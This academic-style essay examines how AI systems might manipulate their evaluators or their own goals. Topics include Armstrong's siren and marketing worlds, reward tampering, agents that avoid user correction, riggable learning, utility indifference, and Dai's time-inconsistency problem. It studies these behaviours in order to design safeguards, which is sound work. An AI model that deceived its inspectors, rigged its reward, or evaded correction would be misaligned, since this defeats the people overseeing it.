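An outcome can also influence an evaluator who only inspects it. Armstrong's *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014) describes a hypothetical evil AI whose makers allow it only to propose future worlds. If people inspect a world and approve it, that world comes about exactly as proposed. The AI's best chance of doing harm is to design a *siren world*, which looks irresistible but conceals terrible suffering.

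In Armstrong's description, the siren world at first looks complicated and wrong to the person inspecting it, but slightly intriguing. As she looks closer, she seems to learn more about what makes a life worthwhile, and each doubt she raises leads to further confirmation. The world also contains suffering, but at a level of complexity she will never be able to grasp.

The argument does not depend on the evil AI. If such a world is possible, an unrestricted search through all possible worlds will eventually find it, whatever the searcher's motives. Armstrong got the idea from Christiano's indirect normativity, which he understood to involve such a search.

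Armstrong accepts that good worlds may outnumber siren worlds, since a siren world needs extra machinery to hide its misery. He also worries about *marketing worlds*, which need not hide anything evil but in which everything serves to impress the inspector. Suppose one superintelligence looks after happy, independent people and another controls human-like puppets. If an inspector scores both worlds for happiness, the puppet world can score higher, because the puppets do whatever raises the score while the happy people also do other things. Adding more checks does not solve the problem, because the search then favours worlds that pass all of them.

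The danger depends on how hard one searches. Suppose that one world in a million scores high enough to accept, that one in a trillion is a marketing world, and that marketing worlds always score highest. Someone who searches ten trillion worlds and takes the best is almost certain to get a marketing world, while someone who picks at random among the acceptable worlds has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting one.

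This is why Armstrong argues for accepting a world that is good enough instead of looking for the best. He also considers searching fewer worlds. With the numbers above, a thousand random worlds would almost certainly include no marketing world, but probably no acceptable one either. He therefore suggests searching only the futures that could follow from, say, 25 realistic yes-or-no decisions. That gives about 33 million worlds, which are more likely than random ones to include something acceptable. This safeguard fails if one of the decisions is to switch on an AI that is trying to win the inspector's approval.

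A commenter objected that nobody can simulate whole universes, and asked how anyone could be seduced by "a siren that can't sing to me". Armstrong replied that the problem arises in Christiano's proposal, and would also arise if people asked an AI to simulate the results of its plan, glanced at them and approved. The second case is much closer to ordinary practice. Williams and colleagues' language models also learned to produce whatever got a thumbs up.

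Idealisation helps against siren worlds, since a fully informed evaluator would know about the hidden suffering. It helps less against marketing worlds, because she could be persuaded by a world while learning what it would be like to live there. If she inspects a persuasive world first, it may change how she judges all the others. Using a fresh copy of her for each world would stop the influence from carrying over, but each copy would still score a world after being influenced by it. Showing her only a brief summary would protect her, but she would then lack the full information that was supposed to qualify her as a judge.

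### Evaluators who know that their scores decide

Evaluators might also give misleading scores on purpose. Suppose that two idealised agents score three options from 0 to 10, and the AI brings about the option with the highest total:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Evaluator 2 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Total | 12 | 15 | 10 |

If both are honest, Y wins, and each gets an option she likes nearly as much as her favourite. But if evaluator 1 reports 0 for Y, Y's total falls to 7 and X wins with 12. Evaluator 1 then gets her favourite, and evaluator 2 gets an option she would honestly score at 2.

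Evaluator 2 may respond by reporting 0 for both X and Y. X and Z then tie at 10, and Y, the best compromise, gets 0. If a coin toss breaks the tie, the average result by their honest scores is 5 for evaluator 1 and 6 for evaluator 2. Both would have done better with Y, which evaluator 1 honestly scores at 8 and evaluator 2 at 7. The 10-point limit did not prevent this because they exaggerated by lowering scores.

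The evaluators can leave this outcome if they can see each other's reports and revise their own. Evaluator 1 does better by raising her score for Y to 10, which creates a three-way tie worth 6 to her on average. Evaluator 2 then does better by giving Y any score above 0, because Y wins outright and is worth 7 to her, more than the 6⅓ she could expect from the tie. Y wins as a compromise because both prefer it to a lottery between their favourites. If they must report only once, each guessing what the other will do, they can easily fail to reach this compromise.

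Idealisation makes evaluators better at this kind of calculation but does not obviously make them more honest. An AI with an accurate model of each evaluator could infer her preferences from the model instead of asking her to report them. This would catch evaluator 1 if she privately valued Y at 8 while reporting 0. But a deliberator with unlimited time and complete control over her surroundings could train herself to despise Y, and the AI would find a sincere score of 0. To prevent this, the designers would have to record her preferences before she learned how the AI would use them. Christiano's deliberators learn this very early, because their task is to decide what the AI should pursue.

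## Fixing the utility functions in advance

Recording people's preferences before they learn how the AI will use them guards against strategic scoring. It also keeps the AI's choice from affecting the standard that guides that choice, provided the record is complete before the AI chooses and no action of the AI can alter it.

Fixing the utility function in advance means settling on one function, u\*, and having the AI bring about the outcome w with the highest u\*(w). The same u\* must apply to every outcome, and the AI must have no way to change it. u\* can be fixed without anyone knowing it, just as a dead man's sealed will is fixed before his heirs read it.

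In the three-option table, fixing u_0 selects A. C's high self-rating no longer counts, because it comes from an evaluator who would exist only if C were chosen. But A is also the only unstable option in the table, and fixing u_0 excludes the regret of the people in A for the same reason that it excludes the contentment of the people in C.

### What the designers could fix

How much protection the remedy gives depends on what exactly the designers fix.

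Designers could record people's present preferences, including those based on mistakes, and hold them fixed as the AI's goal. The AI then gains nothing by changing anyone's mind, and there are no deliberators for it to influence. But if Fred wants a diamond and chooses box A because he wrongly believes the diamond is there, the AI will give him box A even though the diamond is in box B.

They could instead fix the result of an idealisation that starts from the people alive now. This corrects Fred's mistake, and the chosen outcome cannot alter the result, because the idealisation starts from people as they were before the choice. But the deliberators may still adapt their conclusion to a reluctant AI, unless they work in isolation or the AI holds their conclusion constant when it compares its policies.

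Designers could instead fix only the procedure for idealising preferences. Suppose the AI must serve whatever citizens vote for after twenty years of public debate. It cannot replace the vote with another procedure, but during those years it can influence the debate and who is there to vote.

| What the designers fix | Can the outcome change the function? | Can the AI sway the deliberation? | Does it correct mistakes? |
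|---|---|---|---|
| Present preferences | No | There is none | No |
| Result of an idealisation | No | Yes, without further safeguards | Yes |
| Procedure only | Yes | Yes | If the procedure does |

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with an envelope. An AI told to maximise the reward function that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago has a fixed goal. An AI told to maximise whatever reward function the envelope will contain in an hour can write its own goal and put it in. A third AI is told to maximise the reward function the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the AI on. It can still put a message in the envelope, but it learns nothing from doing so about what would otherwise have been there. So fixing a procedure can be enough, provided the AI cannot influence the procedure's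 inputs either.

### Judging the future by the current function

Fixing a utility function is of little use if the AI can later swap it for another. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that gives every situation the top score of 1. If the agent evaluates the future with the function it will have then, typing the command is its best option. If it uses its present function, typing the command scores badly, because an agent that no longer cares about chess will win fewer games.

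Everitt and colleagues conclude that an agent's ability to modify itself is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the consequences and evaluates them with its current utility function. A chess-playing agent without this foresight might carelessly change its goal, expecting to go on playing chess as before. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains an earlier proof that an agent meeting both conditions will not choose to change its utility function. That proof assumes that the agent modifies itself only when doing so strictly increases the value it expects. Everitt and colleagues point out that the proof shows only that some best policy avoids such changes, and they prove that essentially every best policy does.

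Preserving a goal is a mixed blessing when the goal is wrong, as a puzzle from Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, makes clear. An agent moves around a grid, pushing rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds there and no rocks, but by mistake they have given it a function that rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. On certain other squares, the agent can change the function itself. What happens depends on how the agent plans:

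- A standard agent, which adds up the rewards it will actually receive, changes its function to reward both rocks and diamonds and then collects both.
- An agent that judges the future by its current function, and foresees that a different function would make it behave differently, keeps away from the user and collects rocks.
- An agent that judges the future by its current function, but plans as if it will go on acting on that function whatever happens, has no reason to avoid the user. The user corrects it, and it collects diamonds.

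At step k, a standard agent maximises the sum of R_t(S_t) over the later steps t, where S_t is the state of the world at step t and R_t is the function the agent will have then. The other two agents maximise the sum of R_k(S_t), using their present function for every later step. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between these two depends on whether it matters more to protect the function from accidents or to let the user change it.

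An AI that defends its utility function would protect a mistaken version of someone's idealised preferences as carefully as the correct one. An AI that accepts correction avoids this, but its function is fixed for only one decision at a time, and whoever supplies the corrections determines the later decisions. The results also rest on assumptions that may fail in practice, such as that the function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can inspect the function, the agent may have a reason to change it in order to convince them that it will cooperate.

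### Learning a function without influencing it

An AI will rarely know u\* exactly, so it has to learn about u\* from people while already acting on their behalf. Armstrong and colleagues ask when an AI can do this without manipulating what it learns. They define a *learning process* as a function that takes the agent's complete history of actions and observations and gives the probability that each candidate reward function is the right one.

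The process is *uninfluenceable* if the right function depends only on what the environment is like. The agent's actions can then help to reveal the function but cannot change it. In symbols, there is some probability P(R | μ) of each reward function R in each environment μ, such that after any history h

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h).

The process is *riggable* if the agent, by choosing its policy, can change the average reward function it expects to end up with. If that average is the same for every policy, from every point in the history, the process is *unriggable*.

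Their example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what a parent advises. The child can ask only one parent and will treat the answer as final. Rewards come more easily to a banker, who gets 10, than to a doctor, who gets 1. Whether the child can rig the answer depends on what the parents would say:

- Suppose the parents agree, and the child does not know which career they favour. Asking either parent reveals the answer, so the process is uninfluenceable.
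- Suppose each parent is equally likely to name either career, whatever the other would say. The chance of banking is one half whomever the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But in a family where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the career still depends on whom the child asks, so the process is not uninfluenceable.
- Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The process is riggable, because choosing a parent amounts to choosing a career.

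In the last case, let asking the mother cost 1 point, whichever career is right:

| Scored by | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| The banker's reward function | 9 | 10 |
| The doctor's reward function | 0 | 1 |

A child who asks the mother will end up with the banker's function and a score of 9, while a child who asks the father will end up with the doctor's function and a score of 1. The child therefore asks the mother, even though asking the father is better by both of the functions that could turn out to be right.

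Bykvist's lives X and Y have the same structure. Both evaluators preferred X, but Y had the higher self-rating, and he was willing to say that Y was better for the person. Armstrong and colleagues treat the child's choice as a malfunction. I think both verdicts are reasonable in their own settings. Bykvist's evaluators are people someone might become, and each would have her own life to assess, whereas the child's two functions are guesses at the answer to a single question. Accepting a loss to hear the convenient answer does not make it correct.

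Much of the disagreement about fixing the utility functions in advance is over which of these settings idealised preferences resemble. If there is already a fact about what people would want on reflection, later evaluators, like the parents, provide evidence about it. But if a person's history helps create that fact, there may be nothing yet for the AI to learn.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. They also prove a partial converse, that for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, possibly defined over a larger set of environments, that gives the same average reward function after every history and so leads to the same best behaviour. An agent with an unriggable process never chooses a policy that is certain to do worse than another by every candidate reward function. A riggable process does not always lead to such a choice, but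 one can always reassign its reward functions, leaving the structure of the learning unchanged, so that the agent's best policy is of this kind.

An unriggable process can still be unsafe. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent will play chess as white or black, and its reward function will reward a win for the side it plays. Before the toss, the agent can have the two possible reward functions swapped, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Each function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent arranges the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

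By the partial converse, some uninfluenceable process leads to the same behaviour, but the functions in that process can be very odd. A goal can therefore be foolish even if the AI has no influence over it. For the child whose parents answer independently, Armstrong and colleagues construct such a process in which, if both parents would say "banker", the right function is one and a half times the banker's function minus half the doctor's, which no parent would recognise as their advice.

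### Agents that ask too much or too little

Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents on a small grid based on the career example. Money, worth 10 to a banker, lay in one direction and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, in another. Each step subtracted 0.1 from the agent's score. A standard agent adopted the answer of the first parent it asked. A second agent took the right function to be whatever the mother would say if asked, and the researchers judged both agents by that function.

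When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", both agents ended up with the money. The standard agent visited the mother first, to get an answer it could already predict, and scored 9.5 instead of 9.9. When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent avoided asking and went straight for the money. It valued this outcome at 4.9 because it still treated the two careers as equally likely. By the mother's standard, the outcome was worth −0.1, while the second agent fetched the stethoscope and scored 0.9. When all four combinations of answers were equally likely, the standard agent asked the father because he was nearer. It expected 5.2 but averaged 2.45 by the mother's standard, compared with 5.0 for the agent that asked her.

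The second agent applies a general method. Any learning process becomes uninfluenceable if the AI uses the conclusion the process would have reached had the AI followed a fixed default policy. For idealised preferences, the AI could serve the preferences people would have reached on reflection if nobody had switched it on. Carroll and colleagues' notion of natural shifts relies on a similar counterfactual.

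Everitt and colleagues point out that an AI designed this way may ignore a correction that its users would not have made under the default policy. They also warn that an AI unable to influence its goal can still have a reason to learn more about it, possibly by interrogating people against their will. Alternatively, the AI could infer the intended utility function directly from what users say and do. The designers must then tell it how people's behaviour relates to what they want, and if the designers get this wrong, the AI may dismiss good evidence.

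The method also requires a great deal of work from its designers before the AI starts. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. Even in the career example, someone would have to define exactly what counts as a parent and what counts as asking.

### Making the AI indifferent to a change of goal

In *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), Armstrong describes an agent that refuses to learn because it judges the future by its current values. It gives even odds to two theories, one that cakes are good and one that deaths are good. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask which theory is right before it acts.

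If the agent asks, it will act on the answer. Under its current fifty-fifty mixture, one cake is worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5, so asking is worth 1 on average. The agent doesn't ask, because it can get 1.5 by simply causing the three deaths. If it instead scored each later action by the theory it will by then know to be right, the cake would be worth 1 and the deaths 3. Asking would then be worth 2 on average, and the agent would ask.

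This seems to contradict the lesson of the chess agent, which went wrong by failing to use its current utility function. But the cake-or-death agent's current function is a provisional guess, so the agent should keep trying to answer the same question and be willing to change its estimate of the answer.

Scoring by the right theory is not enough if the agent can predict the reply. If it knows it will be told that cakes are good, asking is worth 1 and staying ignorant is worth 1.5, so it again prefers not to ask. To prevent this, Armstrong required that no action change the probability the agent expects to assign to any theory, whatever fact is taken as given. He was not sure how to build an agent that met this condition, so he also proposed a cruder design.

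The *indifferent* agent does change its utility function, but it has no stake in whether the change happens. When a signal tells it to give up function u and adopt function v, its score becomes

v − E(v | the change happens) + E(u | the change fails),

where E stands for an expected value at the time of the change. The signal passes through a random device that has a tiny chance of blocking it for good, which is what "the change fails" refers to.

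Suppose the agent expects to score 7 on u if it keeps u. The formula adds 3 points if v is a difficult goal on which the agent expects 4, and subtracts 3 if v is an easy goal on which it expects 10. The agent expects a total of 7 either way, so it gains nothing by steering towards an easy goal. Armstrong proves that such an agent acts purely on u before the change and purely on v after it, and that it gets no benefit from speeding up or preventing the change.

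The drawback is that the agent plans badly for the change in its utility function. An agent that collects rocks today and will collect diamonds tomorrow would smash every diamond in reach if this got it one more rock. If the agent could do more for u by acting later, it also waits, even though by then it will be working for v and will never take the action. Armstrong also mentions the worry that the agent might not maintain the machinery that updates its values, or might build other agents that lack this machinery.

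The formula removes the incentive to change the goal but does not forbid the change. If turning people into the contented inhabitants of C happened to produce slightly more of u, the correction terms would not penalise it. The formula also does not specify which signals the agent should obey, though Armstrong wants the agent to resist illegitimate ones.

### Wei Dai's dilemma

All these designs leave open whose preferences the AI should serve, and as of what date. Dai (2010), in *The Preference Utilitarian’s Time Inconsistency Problem*, a LessWrong post, compares three answers for an AI that is supposed to satisfy everyone:

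- U(w) adds up how well w satisfies the people who exist in w. The AI might kill everyone now alive and create people who are easier to satisfy, or talk the existing ones into contentment.
- U′(w) adds up how well w satisfies the people who exist when the AI makes each decision. The AI can no longer gain by replacing them, but its goal changes whenever someone is born or dies.
- U″(w) adds up how well w satisfies the people who existed at one fixed date. The goal is now constant, but those people's preferences govern everything that happens afterwards.

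Dai argues that an AI that starts with U′ will modify itself to use U″. Suppose the residents of a valley want its forest to last, but their grandchildren will prefer a reservoir. Under U′, the AI will protect the forest for fifty years and then flood it. The present residents score a lasting forest at 10 and one that lasts fifty years at 3, so the AI can gain 7 points today by rewriting its goal to U″, which refers to the present residents for ever. The grandchildren then have no say, although nobody decided to exclude them.

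In the comments on *The Preference Utilitarian’s Time Inconsistency Problem*, Mitchell Porter objected that only a badly programmed AI would do this. U′ changes over time and U″ does not, so they are different functions, and an AI that maximises one should not adopt the other. He added that the phrase "current utility function" is ambiguous when the function depends on time.

Designers could clear up the ambiguity without freezing the goal in at least two ways. The AI could score each year's events by the preferences of the people alive in that year. This would remove its reason to freeze its goal but give it a reason to make later generations easy to please. Or it could plan like the agent in the grid that accepts correction, serving the present residents without defending their preferences against later ones. That AI would protect the forest and later flood it, wasting the resources it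 had used on protection, but it would neither freeze its goal nor shape people to be easy to please. So designers can escape the dilemma if they accept an AI that undoes its own work.

Stuart Armstrong suggested a simple fix in the same discussion. Each decision affects both how well things go by people's current utility functions and what those functions will become. He proposed that the AI count only the first effect and treat any death as a large loss. For example, it would use a remote tribe's current preferences to decide whether to industrialise the tribe. If it went ahead, it would base later decisions on the tribe's new preferences.

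One commenter replied by describing an AI that can save someone's life only by freezing her body. While frozen, she has no current utility function, so the AI could disregard her completely. More generally, satisfying a person may unavoidably change her in ways she does not foresee and the AI cannot explain to her. Another commenter asked what would stop the AI from immediately rewriting itself to care only about people's present utility functions. This is Dai's original problem. Armstrong accepted that the fix did not work as he had hoped.

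### The authority of a date

Dai doubts that utilitarians would want the people alive at one arbitrary moment to shape the whole future. Several commenters did not object to this. One of them pointed out that many people now alive care about future people, so a function fixed today already gives future people some weight. Another, Kutta, argued that everything that deserves consideration is already part of what present people would want on reflection, and that adding anything else would be as arbitrary as adopting the goals of a randomly chosen machine.

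This is a good answer to the charge that U″ neglects later people, but a weaker answer to the complaint about authority, because the grandchildren's wishes would count only as far as their grandparents happened to care about them. How much the exact date matters also depends on how far apart the alternatives are. Moving it by a day would change very little, but moving it back to 1500 would change a great deal. Anyone who thinks it would have been wrong to fix the future in 1500 needs a reason to think that we are better placed to do so now.

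The economist Robin Hanson wanted to include everyone who has existed, will exist or could exist. If we leave out possible people, he warned, we may next leave out future people, then animals, and in the end everyone except the designers and their friends. But if every possible utility function gets equal weight, the total is useless, because each function has an opposite that cancels it. Hanson suggested weighting people as in a deal, by what they can offer and how much others with something to offer care about them. A critic replied that once a powerful AI exists, nobody else has anything to offer it. Dai thought the weights would then reflect who had helped to build the AI, which is hardly less arbitrary than choosing a date.

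A more promising reply is to fix a function that gives weight to what later people want. The AI cannot alter this function, so it meets the definition. However, the AI can still alter those people, and if the function gives enough weight to their satisfaction, C again ranks highest.

The designers could therefore make the weight depend on how later people acquire their wishes. Kutta noted that an AI cannot satisfy people by adjusting their preferences if they prefer not to be adjusted. Once u\* includes a dislike of manipulation, that dislike counts against C for as long as the AI operates, whatever the people in C think of manipulation. How well this works depends on how well today's idea of manipulation covers methods that nobody has invented yet. Alternatively, u\* could reward futures whose inhabitants can still change course. Making people easy to please does not directly raise that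 score, although an AI might technically meet this criterion with people who could change course but never think of doing so.

### Moral learning and early pressure

Fixing people's present preferences would preserve whatever moral mistakes they now make. Fixing the result of an idealisation leaves room for anything they could learn by reflecting, and an uninfluenceable learner can spend centuries finding out what that result is. But reflection may not be able to replace experience. An eighteenth-century planter with unlimited time to think might have concluded that slavery was wrong, or he might have needed to experience rebellions and hear testimony from people he would never have chosen to listen to. A defender of idealisation can reply that full information includes knowing what slavery is like for the enslaved. That may be enough, but the idealisation then has to be right the first time,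 because later generations will be unable to amend it.

Letting later people amend a fixed utility function means the AI could again find a way to rig the result. Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise. The AI learns in an uninfluenceable way, and users can also change the learning process itself, but the AI plans as if they never will, so it has no reason to resist such changes. This protects later people's power to correct mistakes better than a permanently fixed function does, though it relies on those people still having the judgement to use that power well.

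If the designers name a future date, people will also know when to apply pressure. A government that knows the AI will record its citizens' preferences on 1 January has a strong reason to try to change them in December. Earlier AI systems could do the same through conversations like those in Teng and colleagues' experiment. Idealisation would undo only the changes that depended on falsehoods. To avoid the others, the designers could use a date that has already passed, like the envelope filled an hour ago, but they would lose what people had learned since then and would have to rely on records made for other purposes.

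### Preferences about distant situations

A fixed function has to score futures very unlike the present, and some of people's opinions about such futures are more trustworthy than others. Suppose a rich man believes that poor people should save, and that he would want to do so himself if he were poor. He also imagines that his personal accountant would still be there to advise him on how to save. In fact, if he were poor, he would spend his money and save little.

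The mistake about the accountant is factual, so idealisation would correct it. The conflict over saving is harder to resolve. If the AI goes by what the man would want once he was poor, feedback returns, because this may depend on how he became poor. Medical bills, drink and a single bad investment could each leave him with a different attitude, so an AI that chose how he became poor would also be choosing his attitude. If the AI's goal is instead fixed in advance by his present preferences, the AI cannot gain by changing him, but he may end up poor and bound by principles he held when he was rich and no longer accepts.

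The AI could reduce the risk by avoiding situations in which it is unclear what people's preferences are or whether they still apply. Suppose people could copy their minds into computers, but much was lost in the copying. The chance that everything valuable about human life has gone missing is reason enough for the AI to avoid creating a world of such copies, even if it hasn't worked out how much their preferences count. A future in which people travel in spaceships but want much the same things as now would be strange, but not ambiguous in this way. A world of voluntary slaves would be morally much more doubtful, even though its technology would be familiar.

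This caution counts against C in the three-option table, since only C's own evaluator favours it. But it would also have counted against some real improvements, such as letting women vote, which many people once found at least as unsettling as we might find a world of copied minds.

Caution of this kind does not help with A, which could be an ordinary future. Suppose the AI brings A about, and the people living there prefer B and ask the AI to switch to it. The AI refuses because u_0 still ranks A above B. If their protests might succeed, the AI also has a reason to suppress them, unless u_0 gives suppression a large penalty.

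A defender can compare this to Alice, who asked her assistant to ignore her later requests for fast food. We often think it right to hold people to such commitments. But Alice made the request herself, about her own diet, whereas many of the people in A may have been born after the utility functions were fixed and never agreed to anything. The people who did agree preferred A to B by a single point, and they might gladly have given up that point to spare everyone the regret. But if u_0 already includes their concern about the regret, A still scores higher, and if u_0 leaves it out, the AI has no reason to ask them whether they would give up the point.

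## Restricting the choice to top-ranked options

An AI that follows u_0 brings about A, although the people in A would prefer B. Designers could prevent this by limiting the AI to options that some evaluator ranks top. Much then depends on which evaluator they mean, and at least three different rules fit the description:

- A *stability filter* admits only stable options, which still come first for the evaluators they produce.
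- A *fixed shortlist* admits only the options at the top of a ranking that the designers settled beforehand. Preferences that exist later decide among them.
- A *first-choice draw* takes each evaluator's favourite option, ignores how strongly she prefers it, and selects one of the favourites at random.

### Ratifiability and Death in Damascus

Decision theorists call the stability filter a *ratifiability* requirement. According to *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey introduced the idea to deal with problems in which a choice is evidence about the state of the world but does not affect it. Informally, an act is ratifiable if it is optimal when you choose it.

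In the best-known case without a ratifiable act, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978, a man must be in either Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow. Death has predicted where he will go and will be waiting there. As *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* explains, if the man thinks Death will probably be in Damascus, he does better to go to Aleppo. But once he notices that he is about to go to Aleppo, he has strong evidence that Death will be there, and Damascus looks safer.

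The man goes back and forth like the woman in Bykvist's marriage case, but her choice changes what she wants, while his changes only what he believes about a prediction that Death has already made. He wants to stay alive throughout. In *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, Weirich (1986) defines his subject as choices among options that change a person's beliefs and desires and so change how good the options look to her. This definition covers both cases, but his examples all concern beliefs, so his conclusions need checking before anyone applies them to preferences.

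The Alignment Forum's *Death in Damascus* shows how such instability can cost money. Someone offers the man a $1 ticket that pays $11 if he survives. If he does not update his beliefs while deciding, he buys it. He then realises that Death will be wherever he is going and the ticket is worthless, so he sells it back for a cent. A wedding planner and a divorce lawyer could take money from Bykvist's woman in a similar way. Here there is no decision that you would not revise, so you cannot follow the natural advice to keep reconsidering until you reach one.

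### Herlitz's stability condition

Herlitz (2019), in *Stable and unstable choices*, proposes a test related to ratifiability, but for methods of choosing rather than options. The paper opens with a joke about John, who prefers strawberry ice cream until he chooses it, then prefers chocolate until he chooses that. Herlitz argues that it is irrational to accept a decision method or moral theory if merely choosing its best option can make that option no longer best by the same method. ("Best" here means no worse than any alternative.) He directs this argument at theories of fair distribution that give weight to the status quo, because acting on such a theory changes the status quo.

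An AI that always serves the preferences of the moment fails Herlitz's test. It chooses A because u_0 ranks A first, but u_A then ranks B first. An AI that keeps using u_0 passes, since u_0 still ranks A first after the choice. An AI that picks the option with the highest self-rating also passes, because C still has the highest self-rating once it comes about. Herlitz's argument is therefore a good reason not to let the standard change with the choice, but it does not favour a stability filter over fixing the utility function in advance.

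*Anders Herlitz on unstable choices* (2020), a commentary on the paper, raises two objections. One is that some experiences reasonably change how people evaluate them. Someone who has never had a child, for example, may not be able to judge what it is like until she has one. According to the commentary, Herlitz can accommodate this if a theory evaluates options in the light of the relevant experience. Idealised evaluators already know what each life is like but may still disagree, and this reply does not resolve their disagreement.

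The other objection uses a theory with two aims. As long as anyone's welfare is below 4, the aim is to make the worst-off person as well off as possible. Once everyone is above 4, the aim is to minimise inequality. Suppose two people start with welfare of 3.5 and 3, and an AI can move them either to 100 and 4.1 or to a million and 4.2. The AI chooses the second option because the worse-off person then gets 4.2 instead of 4.1. But both people are now above 4, so the theory recommends the first option, which is less unequal.

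According to the commentary, nothing about this is suspicious. Still, an AI following the theory would make someone extremely well off and then immediately take nearly all of it away. A stability filter would choose 100 and 4.1 from the start, which is where the theory ends up anyway.

### What a stability filter lets through

A stability filter removes A and keeps B and C in the three-option table, and it removes every option in the marriage case. Neither result helps much with the outcomes that worried us most, in which people are content with something terrible. C passes because its inhabitants love it, even though every other evaluator ranks it last. *Anders Herlitz on unstable choices* treats Herlitz's condition as necessary but not sufficient for a plausible theory, and we should likewise not treat passing a stability filter as sufficient for an option to be acceptable.

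Armstrong's *Values determined by “stopping” properties* describes two kinds of people who might exist at the end of a long process of changing values. The "lotus-eaters" have followed hedonism to its logical conclusion. The "mindless outsourcers" are uploaded minds that have destroyed their own identities under competitive pressure to be efficient. In *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, he identifies a weakness in procedures that stop once a person feels no further urge to change her morality: the morality is judged by its own standards, so a mistake at the start can easily make the procedure stop in the wrong place. A stability filter has the same weakness, because the people an outcome produces decide whether that outcome passes.

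The outsourcers also expose a gap in the definition. Tying for first place is enough to make an option stable, so if an outcome leaves nobody with any preferences between options, every option ties and the outcome is stable. Designers could close this gap by requiring an outright win, but the lotus-eaters' outcome could still pass, because they might well prefer their lives to every alternative.

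The filter also gives an AI new ways to get an option admitted. For example, A is unstable because its inhabitants would prefer B. If the AI first makes B impossible, only A and C remain. A's evaluator scores A at 4 and C at 0, so A becomes stable. Designers can prevent this by testing every option against all the options available at the start.

Stopping the AI from changing the inhabitants is harder. Let A\* be the same future as A, except that the AI also gives the inhabitants a treatment that makes them prefer A\* to B. A\* passes the filter even though A does not.

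### A shortlist fixed in advance

With a fixed shortlist, the present evaluator's ranking comes first. Economists often describe choice using such sets. For example, *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (Brandt and Harrenstein, 2009) uses functions that return a set of acceptable options from those available. In the standard case, an option is in the set if no other available option is preferred to it. If several options tie for the top, something other than the ranking has to break the tie.

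*Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) describes a voting scheme that breaks ties in a similar way. A "dictator" always gets one of his favourite options. If he has several, a "prime henchman" chooses among them. Neither man can gain by lying about his preferences. If an AI used a fixed shortlist, the people alive now would have the dictator's role and later people would have the henchman's. But the henchman's preferences are set before anyone votes, whereas an AI may influence what later people want, or who they are.

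Feedback can therefore continue within the shortlist. For example, the residents of the valley might be indifferent between keeping the forest and building a reservoir, and leave the decision to their grandchildren. If an AI runs the schools, it can teach the grandchildren to want either. If people who grow up beside either one come to want the other, neither option is stable. And if the AI picks whichever option has the higher self-rating, it again has a reason to produce people who are easy to please.

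The shortlist limits the damage. The present residents rank both options equally, so by their standards they lose nothing, whichever option the grandchildren choose. An AI that served only the present residents' ranking would have nothing to gain by steering the decision, unless those residents care how it is made. But it would also have no reason to avoid influencing the grandchildren by accident.

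Exact ties will be rare if the evaluator gives every option a precise score. In the three-option table, only A is at the top, so a strict shortlist gives the same result as fixing u_0. Designers could instead admit every option within a set margin of the top score. A margin of one point admits A and B. The evaluators produced by A and B both prefer B, so later preferences can settle the choice without conflict. A margin of six points also admits C, and C is then chosen if the decision is made by self-ratings.

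The margin is the most that the present evaluator can lose by letting later people decide. If present people have views about how much later people's freedom to decide is worth, u_0 can help set the margin. There seems to be no neutral way to choose it.

### Drawing one evaluator's first choice

A first-choice draw addresses a different problem, that of evaluators who misreport their scores because they know how the AI will use them. In Gibbard's version, someone draws one ballot at random from all those cast, and the option ranked first on it wins.

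No voter can gain by misreporting her preferences. Her ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then the group gets whatever she put first, so she should put her real favourite there. This holds however clever the voters are, which matters when they are idealised agents with unlimited time to look for loopholes. A voter would also gain nothing by training herself to despise a compromise, since the draw ignores everything below first place.

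In the earlier example with two evaluators, this scheme leaves both worse off than the compromise, Y, would. Evaluator 1's favourite, X, and evaluator 2's favourite, Z, each win with probability one half, so evaluator 1 expects (10 + 0)/2 = 5 and evaluator 2 expects (2 + 10)/2 = 6. Y would have given them 8 and 7. Even when both vote honestly, their expected scores are the same as in the coin toss between X and Z that resulted when both exaggerated.

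The evaluators would each do better if both dishonestly named Y as their favourite, but they are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by being honest. If evaluator 1 names X while evaluator 2 names Y, evaluator 1 expects (10 + 8)/2 = 9 instead of 8. If evaluator 2 names Z while evaluator 1 names Y, evaluator 2 expects 8.5 instead of 7.

Giving the evaluators unequal chances does not help unless the inequality is large. If the draw picks evaluator 1 with probability p, then

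evaluator 1 expects 10p, which is less than 8 when p < 0.8

evaluator 2 expects 2p + 10(1 − p), which is less than 7 when p > 0.375.

For any p between 0.375 and 0.8, both evaluators would prefer a certain Y to the draw. At p = 0.9, evaluator 1 would prefer the draw, but only because it would nearly always give her the option she ranks first.

Gibbard shows that the difficulty is general. His main theorem says that any scheme that turns rankings without ties into probabilities, and gives nobody a reason to misreport, is a random mixture of two kinds of rule: those where a single voter's ballot determines the result, and those where only two fixed options can ever win. For example, a scheme built from the second kind could draw two options at random and hold a majority vote between them. This gives compromises a chance, but an AI that drew two disasters would have to bring one of them about.

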